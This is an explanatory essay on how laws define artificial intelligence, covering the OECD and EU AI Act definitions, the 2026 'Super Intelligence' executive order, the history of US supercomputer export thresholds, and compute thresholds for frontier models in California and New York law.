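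In a less noticed edit, the OECD removed "human-defined" from its description of objectives. It gave ChatGPT as an example of a system that acquires its objectives without explicit programming, partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that such objectives are not "human-defined". The argument was not very strong, because the developer chooses what to reward during training, but the new wording rules it out.

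Other edits had little to do with new technology. The OECD rephrased the old text's statement that AI systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy" because readers could have taken it to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time. The OECD also updated the definition before finishing a wider review of its AI principles, partly to encourage the EU and Japan to use the same wording in the rules they were preparing.

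U.S. federal law still uses a definition that its drafters replaced three years ago, because Congress has not adopted the revision. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the U.S. Code as still requiring "human-defined objectives" and listing only the three original outputs.

### The EU's list of techniques

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its definition already mentioned content. However, a system counted as AI only if its developers had used a technique from an annexed list. The list had three groups:

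- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as data arrive), and search and optimization methods

The Commission wanted the list of techniques to provide legal certainty, and the proposal would have let the Commission add to the list as the field developed. The third group, which included "statistical approaches" and "optimization methods", caused most of the problems. Read literally, the first term covered a shop that forecasts next month's sales from an average of past months, and the second covered a delivery company's route planner. The rest of the definition did not exclude them, because a sales forecast is a prediction and a route is a recommendation.

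Businesses and some member governments objected that the act would regulate ordinary statistics and software. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a version that kept the first two groups and dropped the third. The adopted act has no annexed list. It mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches only in recital 12, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the definition but is not itself a rule.

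Guidance has partly restored the list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the examples from the second group almost word for word and add "search and optimisation methods" from the third. Legislators had deleted that phrase from the binding text because it covered too much.

### The seven elements

The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on February 6, 2025, days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements.

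| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based" | Hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | No software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control | Fully manual tools |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Optional, because of the word "may" | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encodes, or that behavior or data imply | Almost nothing |
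| "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | Derives outputs through AI techniques | Software that only follows human-written rules, and some simple models |
| Outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects, data flows or digital spaces | Passive systems |

The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. A system qualifies even if a person types in the data, as long as it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Human review of the output does not exclude a system from the definition. A recruiting tool that recommends candidates produces a "recommendation" if a person evaluates it and a "decision" if the employer applies it automatically, and the definition covers both. The long dispute over human involvement in hiring laws therefore does not arise under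 this definition.

Six of the elements exclude hardly any software, so whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The OECD and the European Commission use the same phrase but explain that word differently. The OECD applies it to a system in use, which infers how to generate an output when it receives an input and computes the output through a model. The Commission reads the phrase as referring to the building phase, when the system derives its way of producing outputs through AI techniques.

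Suppose an estate agent decides from experience that a flat is worth 50,000 euros plus 3,000 euros per square meter, and writes a program that uses this formula. A statistician has a computer fit a formula to past sales and gets the same two numbers. Both programs then do the same arithmetic. Under the OECD's explanation, it is hard to say why only one of them infers, since each computes an output from an input using a model of prices. Under the Commission's explanation, only the statistician's program could qualify, because only its formula was derived from data.

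The Commission's reading makes the test easier to apply to rule-based software, but it also makes the definition depend partly on how software works, although the wording seems to concern only what software does. Someone who examines only what a program does may be unable to tell whether it counts as AI. Likewise, an autodialer's legal status depended on a number generator that the person called could not detect.

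### Four programs under the EU test

A spreadsheet formula that adds a column of figures runs on a machine, produces its result without further help and may influence a budget, but it doesn't meet the definition of AI because a person wrote the rule. The European Commission treats standard spreadsheets as "basic data processing", along with databases that filter customers by purchase and software that calculates the average answer in a survey. Dashboards that chart sales without recommending anything also fall outside the definition.

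The exclusion covers only spreadsheets without AI functions. Office programs now commonly include an assistant that can write formulas or predict missing values. The assistant is plainly AI, but it is less clear whether a formula it wrote counts as a rule "defined solely by natural persons" (recital 12) once an employee has checked and saved it.

The statistician's program uses the simplest form of linear regression. It assumes that price = *a* + *b* × area, and chooses the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices. The program is learning from labeled examples, which the guidelines elsewhere call supervised learning and include among the machine learning approaches they count as AI techniques.

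The same guidelines nevertheless seem to exclude it. They exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the grounds that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing. This ambiguous wording could exclude regression itself or only software that makes regression faster, and the surrounding examples fit the second reading better. They include two systems that engineers would call AI, a machine learning model that approximates clouds or turbulence inside a conventional weather simulation and a system that predicts traffic on a satellite link to allocate bandwidth.

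The European Commission suggests that one sign of basic data processing is that people have used a system "in consolidated manner for many years". This is a strange test for a definition meant to last, because a system could fall outside the definition just by aging, with no change in what it does or whom it affects. Regression is about two centuries old, but neural networks have read handwriting on checks since the 1990s, and at some point they too will have been in use for many years.

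The guidelines also exclude programs that a basic statistical rule could match. These fall outside the definition "due to [their] performance", even if they technically use machine learning. The guidelines give trivial examples, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The principle matters more than these examples suggest, because a company might learn only after building a complicated model that the model predicts no better than an average.

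The treatment of logistic regression could have larger consequences. The method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, and lenders have used it for credit scores for decades. The AI Act classifies the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If logistic regression is not AI, a lender that uses it is exempt from the high-risk duties that apply to a competitor using a neural network, even when both refuse loans to the same applicants. A regulator could answer that a score built from dozens of variables does far more than basic data processing. The guidelines allow this argument because they require an assessment of each system's characteristics.

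A traditional chess program considers each of its possible moves, each reply, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the resulting positions with a formula and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. Programmers call this minimax. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked broadly this way.

The guidelines name a minimax chess program as an example of "classical heuristics" that fall outside the definition, because it applies predefined rules and needs no prior learning from data. But minimax is a search method, and a few pages earlier the guidelines count "searching" and "search and optimisation methods" among the operations of logic- and knowledge-based AI, which does not learn from data either. They also call an expert system for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, though it too applies rules that people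 wrote. A wrong diagnosis does more harm than a bad chess move, but no principle in the text clearly separates the two programs.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still searches through moves, but since 2020 it has scored positions with a neural network trained on data. That network makes it an AI system under the guidelines, so updating one component brought the program under the definition. This has no legal consequences for a chess player, but makers of industrial planning software could bring their products under the definition in the same way, by replacing a hand-written scoring formula with a learned one.

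A language model is an easy case under the EU test. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, which the guidelines give as an example of self-supervised learning, and it produces content. Its status would have been just as clear under the Commission's 2021 proposal. All the uncertainty in the EU test concerns older and simpler software. The act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and the guidelines do not discuss where a model ends and a system begins. Sun and colleagues found no agreement on that boundary.

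National regulators and companies cannot treat these answers as final, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The European Commission also plans to update the guidelines as new questions and uses arise. In the SCHUFA case, the court read "decision" broadly to avoid leaving people without protection. A similar concern could lead it to hold that a credit-scoring system based on logistic regression "infers".

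### Simple instruments in American courts

The federal courts have also found AI difficult to define for their own rules, as Law360 reported in 2026. One draft rule of evidence published for comment in August 2025 avoids the term "AI". It would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts.

This wording covers far more than AI, so the draft exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments". That exemption presumably covers a thermometer but not a program that reconstructs a crash from video. Breath analyzers, phone location records and software that matches DNA profiles are harder to classify. The exemption could become as outdated as the hacking law's exclusion for calculators and "similar" devices.

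### Copies and cross-references

Legislatures reuse the OECD's wording because it is available and other governments have accepted it. Colorado's 2024 AI act covered any machine-based system that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Texas used nearly the same words in an AI law passed in 2025. A 2024 California law, which gave several state statutes a common definition, also copied the inference test but left out the OECD's list of outputs. California therefore won't have to amend such a list when new kinds of output appear.

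The copies are not exact. Colorado left out autonomy and adaptiveness. Autonomy is a necessary condition in the EU, but such a weak one that omitting it probably made little difference in Colorado. Colorado's more revealing change was to exclude calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets, among other things, from its definition of a "high-risk" system unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

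A calculator does not infer in the Commission's sense, so it should not need an exclusion. Legislators may have added one only for certainty, as Judge Chang thought the Illinois legislature did when it excluded written signatures from its biometric law. But a lawyer could argue that excluding calculators implies that the general definition would otherwise cover them, much as Easterbrook used the exclusion of typewriters from the hacking law. Colorado repealed the act before anyone could raise the point.

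A legislature can also cite a definition in another law instead of repeating it. This keeps the wording consistent, but it does not guarantee that later amendments carry over. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute citing another by section number normally adopts that section as it stood when the citing statute was enacted, while a reference to a general subject normally follows the law on that subject as it changes. If Congress updated the 2020 definition of AI, lawyers would have to check whether each law that cites it used the new version or the old one.

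### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The order changes the name but keeps the legal definition. It defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that the 2020 act already calls artificial intelligence, citing the section of the U.S. Code. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless someone amends them. Another firm, Arnold & Porter, reached the same conclusion in a November note titled "What's In A Name?"

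In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means something that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order's definition covers even a spam filter, because a spam filter makes predictions and decisions in a virtual environment for an objective that people set. A drafter who borrowed that definition for a law on the most powerful systems would therefore regulate most of the software industry. Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence, which Giella reported in December 2026, shows that the risk is real, since he evidently meant something narrower than the order's definition.

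Some officials have refused to use the new name. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. Federal agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms in use, sometimes on the same page. A company bidding for a federal contract may find "SI" in the invitation but "AI" in the statute behind it and in the technical standards it has to meet. Wiley warns that the new term diverges from standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programs.

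Any substantive change will come from another part of the order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Inside the Suits (2026) calculates the deadline as November 28 in *The government stops saying AI*. The adviser must also consider changes to the statutory definition of AI. Congress could use the opportunity to adopt the OECD's 2023 edits, but it would also have to decide whether "Super Intelligence" should keep meaning all AI or only the advanced systems the name suggests.

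### Does a broad definition do any harm?

The European Commission responds to complaints that the definition is too broad by saying that the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act. The Act prohibits a few practices, regulates certain high-risk uses and requires transparency in some other cases. A chess program could therefore count as AI under the Act while its maker has no obligations under it.

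This is a good argument, and the hacking law supports it, since other provisions kept its broad definition of "computer" mostly harmless. A broad definition also spares courts arguments about software architecture, and it lets a legislature regulate a new use later without first reconsidering what AI is. A narrow definition would give companies a reason to describe their products as something other than AI.

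But the argument holds only while the other provisions stay in place. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required every organization that provided or professionally used an AI system, whatever the system's risk, to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. The definition alone determined who had this duty, so a company using a route planner had to work out whether the planner "infers". The same problem arises when another legislature copies the definition without the EU's risk categories, a kind of borrowing that Adams and colleagues warn about. For example, only the definition would limit a law requiring businesses to disclose any use of "AI".

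The guidelines also undercut the Commission's answer that a broad definition is harmless. If that were true, the Commission would have had little reason to spend several pages excluding regressions, averages and chess programs. Those exclusions make the definition too narrow, because they apply before anyone considers what a program is used for, and even simple software can be dangerous in a high-risk setting.

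Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is the clearest example of a harmful system that a definition of AI can exclude. From 2016 to 2019 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment from people whose benefits looked too high. The method was wrong for anyone with irregular work, and it led the government to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people. The EU's AI Act lists reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use, but only for AI systems. Averaging income is basic data processing under the Commission's guidelines, so a European copy of Robodebt would probably escape the act's high-risk rules.

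A legislature worried about wrongful debts gains little by limiting its law to debts that a computer "infers". Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation instead refers to "automated processing", which includes simple arithmetic. It could apply to a debt notice issued without human involvement, whatever technique produced the figure. A definition of AI is more useful where the danger comes from the technology itself, for instance because nobody can fully predict or explain what a trained model will do. Even then, the general definitions cover so many ordinary systems that a law aimed at the most capable models needs a further test to identify them.

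## How have numerical thresholds aged?

Laws on the most capable AI models usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The United States had earlier used a numerical threshold to define supercomputers for its export controls. Officials raised that threshold repeatedly between 1994 and 2002, and in 2006 they replaced the unit of measurement.

### When laptops became supercomputers

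Governments use fast computers in weapons programs and encryption, so the United States required a license to export them to many countries. It rated the machines in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits from 1992, when the Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The later rows of the table cover "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

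| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
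| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

The last limit is nearly a thousand times the first, or about one doubling a year, although it applied to fewer countries. In February 2000 the White House (2000) wanted a policy that would remain effective for at least six months. It announced the next increase that August.

Military buyers in Tier 3 faced a lower limit, which was 2,000 MTOPS until 1999. Exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above that level to anyone else in those countries. By 1999, consumer products were about to exceed that level. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Podesta predicted that shoppers would be able to order a laptop above 2,000 MTOPS by mail that fall. Daley held up a Sony PlayStation due out for the holidays and said the old rules would control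 it. *U.S. to Ease Computer Export Controls* (Loeb, 1999) reported that a company would have needed a license to sell the console to China as a "supercomputer".

The new military limit of 6,500 MTOPS could not take effect until Congress had six months to review it, and Apple launched its Power Mac G4 during the review. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* recounts that even the slowest G4 exceeded the old limit. Apple therefore could not freely export the computer to countries on the control list until early 2000, and it used the restriction in an advertisement.

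Business machines soon caught up with the new limits too. In early 2000, the government announced a limit of 12,500 MTOPS for sales without a license to all Tier 3 buyers. CCRE, a group of computer companies, complained that February in *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export* that a server with four of Intel's forthcoming Itanium chips would rate 23,731 MTOPS, and described such servers as standard equipment in many businesses.

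Officials eventually tried to anticipate the market and set the threshold too high. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a server with 32 Itanium chips, a type of server they expected to become common. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified", as IT World Canada reported. Of ten companies the auditors surveyed, only Unisys had a 32-chip Itanium system.

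These revisions kept the limit close to what companies were selling, but its connection with military danger was weak from the start. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the 1999 briefing that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, about half the 1992 limit. Slower computers can often do the same calculations because, as Hamre put it, "smaller machines just work longer." The limit was adopted to keep dangerous machines from certain buyers, but it came to mark the point at which sales were too common to stop. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that GAO found the government had based its increases on the availability of computing power, without clearly identifying which military uses it wanted to prevent.

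### Why officials replaced the unit

Buyers could also link ordinary computers together, which a higher limit could not prevent. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the license requirement began at 28,000 and applied only to individual machines. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a Tier 3 country. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

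Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Even so, the experts GAO consulted considered MTOPS an outdated and invalid basis for deciding which machines needed a license. A month later, the government cited clustering when it raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS, according to the rule reproduced by vLex.

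The formula behind MTOPS had also become a poor way to rank computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that it counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do in bulk for video and sound. Those operations contributed little to scientific work, so the formula overstated some computers' scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers and perform better in some important military applications.

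The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers that are 64 bits or longer. It multiplies the rate of these operations by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. A vector machine therefore needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and other machines needed one above 2.5 trillion.

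While rewriting the rules, the bureau found that officials had forgotten some of the old thresholds. One provision on processing license applications still used 500 MTOPS, which they had "repeatedly overlooked" when they raised the main limit. A separate control aimed at countries accused of supporting terrorism still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of Intel's 386, a chip from the 1980s. The bureau kept that control and converted the threshold to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

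### Two steps from computation to risk

MTOPS measured how fast a machine worked, while the thresholds in AI law are based on the total number of operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled. A computer running at 190,000 MTOPS would need about 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws. Developers reach that figure by running many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

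Legislatures use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and those capabilities as a proxy for how much harm it could cause.

Good evidence links computation to capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase its training compute, data and size together. Performance on particular tasks improves less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply when training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics argue that such jumps partly reflect tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The Institute's article replies that people often need exactly correct answers, so the jumps matter whatever causes them.

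Capability is a less reliable guide to risk. A very capable model may have effective safeguards, while a small model trained only on biological data may help someone design a pathogen. The Institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions built on proxies for proxies are "particularly prone to becoming untethered from their original purpose." It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A developer that wants to avoid legal duties can plan a training run that ends just below the threshold. A threshold can also grow outdated without anyone trying to evade it, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

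### The thresholds in AI law

The table lists the main definitions. "Fine-tuning" means further training of an existing model, and "distillation" means training one model on the outputs of another.

| Rule | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25; others by designation | In force |
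| California SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26, or enough to match a 2024 model trained above 10^26 | Amended |
| SB 1047, final version | Above 10^26 and $100 million; fine-tuned versions of such models from 3 × 10^25 and above $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Above 10^26, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Above 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Amended before taking effect |
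| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Above 10^26, counted as in California | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performed well, or was easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security. The order also set a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that developers had trained the most capable models of the time with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would go beyond existing experience.

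The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and a developer passed it within months. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported using about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. That was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its size, data, test results and number of users.

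The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, add two more thresholds. A model ordinarily counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. This is only an indication, so a model trained solely to transcribe speech can fall outside the category even if its training took more compute than that. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

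The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 included a performance test meant to keep its compute threshold from becoming outdated. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it covered any model expected, given its training compute, to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a 2024 model above that threshold. Companies objected that the bill would hold back innovation, and the Assembly amended it several times. An intermediate version, summarized by the California State Assembly, replaced the performance test with a minimum cost of $100 million and covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The final version exempted fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less.

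The performance test in one draft guarded against covering too few models. It was an alternative to the compute threshold, so it brought in capable models trained with less computation. The cost floor in the other draft guarded against covering too many, since models had to meet it in addition to the compute threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill. He warned that smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the largest and most expensive ones, so a law focused on the latter could create a "false sense of security," the phrase Livermore's analysts had used about supercomputers.

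**SB 53 and the RAISE Act.** A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower California law. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The California State Assembly noted in its bill analysis that developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a simpler transparency report.

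New York's original RAISE Act kept SB 1047's minimum cost and also covered distilled models. JD Supra reports that it covered a distilled model only if the model's computation cost more than $5 million. The legislature removed both provisions in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports, and copied California's definition almost word for word.

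The new wording leaves some doubt about which duties apply to companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a day. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, counts "the original training run" together with later changes, so the firm's version is a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier *developer* as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. The firm used almost none, so the better reading is that it has no duties as a developer. The law firm Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the act covers them.

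### How a fixed threshold loses models

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance, because they improve their algorithms and data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

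If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that took *C* operations will take *C* ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years. For example, if *r* is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in 2026.

| Year | Halving every nine months | Threefold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
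| 2026 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the capability also falls below the EU's threshold after a little more than two years. The published rates are rough. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of between five and fourteen months. They also measured how well models predict text, which may improve at a different pace from the ability to find software flaws or plan an experiment. Even with a fourteen-month halving time, the compute needed falls by more than two thirds in two years.

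Under the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the effective threshold would have fallen as the table shows. In 2026 the draft would have covered a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations if it performed as well as a 2024 model above the threshold. But a developer would have had to predict its model's scores before training and compare them with those of a two-year-old model, perhaps on benchmarks that were no longer used. The fixed threshold in SB 53 avoids that work, but it does not adjust as models need less compute to reach the same performance.

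Whether the loss matters depends on why the legislature wanted a threshold. If the purpose is to examine models that can do things no model has done before, little is lost when a 2024 capability drops below the line, since people have had two years to study it. The loss matters more if the purpose is to prevent particular harms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both concerned with expert-level help in making biological weapons, which is no safer when it comes from a model that was cheap to train. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

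### How a fixed threshold gains developers

Hardware has the opposite effect, because a dollar buys more computation every year. If the price of computation halves every two years, in line with Moore's law, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 costs $50 million in 2026 and $25 million in 2028. More companies can then afford to cross a fixed threshold, including some well behind the leaders.

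*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a finding that the computation used for notable models also grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At a fourfold rate, a developer that starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP reaches 10^26 in six months. Crossing a threshold that no model had reached in 2023 would therefore soon stop being exceptional.

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so counts of models above each threshold rely on outside estimates. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations, the EU's threshold, and only a handful appeared to exceed 10^26. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Even the low estimate of 45 models above 10^26 is higher than the number Epoch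 had identified above 10^25 by June 2025.

The laws also count "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how long the numbers are, a feature they share with the old MTOPS formula. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and often 8-bit ones, because chips process short numbers faster and training still works. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, so the change makes 10^26 operations cheaper without making each operation more useful. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this problem by counting only operations on long numbers. That would not suit AI, which uses short numbers effectively, but a legislature could weight operations by number length.

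SB 1047's cost floor would have exempted developers who crossed the computation threshold cheaply. It would also have made the other drift worse, because the effective threshold would rise as the computation needed for a given capability fell. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a developer could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and 4 × 10^26 in 2028, before spending $100 million. At the threefold rate in the table, the 2028 threshold would be more than 300 times the computation needed to reproduce the 2024 capability.

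California and New York rely on revenue instead. A small company that passes 10^26 operations in 2028 will have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious safety incidents, but it won't need the detailed safety framework that the laws require of large developers. New York's penalty clause names only large developers, so a small one risks little if it makes a mistake. Covering too many small companies therefore does little harm, but revenue, like compute, is only a proxy. A laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties even if it had trained the most capable model.

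### Distillation, reinforcement learning and computation at use

Compute thresholds work best when nearly all of a model's abilities come from one enormous training run, but much recent progress has come from other methods.

In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The small model acquires some of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. It also did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly through large-scale trial and error.

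R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests while staying below the EU and California thresholds. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption and a thirtieth of California's threshold.

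The original RAISE Act would have covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amended act covers them only if their own computation exceeds 10^26 operations. In the EU, when a small model is trained on a large model's answers, the computation used to generate those answers can count toward the small model's total, but it is less clear whether any of the computation that trained the large model also counts.

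In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes additions like this as needing far less computation than the main training run, and notes that estimates of training compute typically leave them out. But when xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as taking about as much computation as the main run.

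SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act handle training after the main run well because they count the computation it uses. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The 2023 order referred only to computation used to train a model, so the developer could have argued that only the main run counted. However, counting later computation means that an update can make a model a frontier model months after its release.

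**Computation at use.** No threshold in the table counts the computation a model uses after training. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 solved more competition problems when it reasoned longer before answering, so a user can now get better performance by giving a model more time as well as by using a larger one. Hamre had observed the same about the computers behind the Stealth fighter. A company can also run many copies of a model on parts of one problem, much as buyers linked uncontrolled computers into clusters.

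It would be hard to add the computation a model uses to answer its users to the total that a threshold counts. A single answer takes very little, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a popular model's answers can together take several orders of magnitude more computation than its training. A legislature that counted every answer would treat a harmless model with many users as more dangerous than a powerful one with few. If it instead counted the most computation a model could use on one task, the model's status would depend on its customers' budgets. Training compute at least stays fixed once the developer stops changing the model.

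### The threshold as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts most of these criticisms but still defends thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It holds that regulators should be able to update the thresholds. On this view, regulators would use them only to select models for closer review, then decide what to do about those models based on that review.

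Training compute suits that role for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can test a model's abilities only afterward. Regulators can check the figure against records of chips and running time. Because large runs are expensive, most universities and small companies stay below the threshold without a special exemption, at least until prices fall. No test of dangerous capability has all these advantages. Developers also can't easily dispute a count of operations, whereas New York employers can dispute whether software "substantially assists" a hiring decision.

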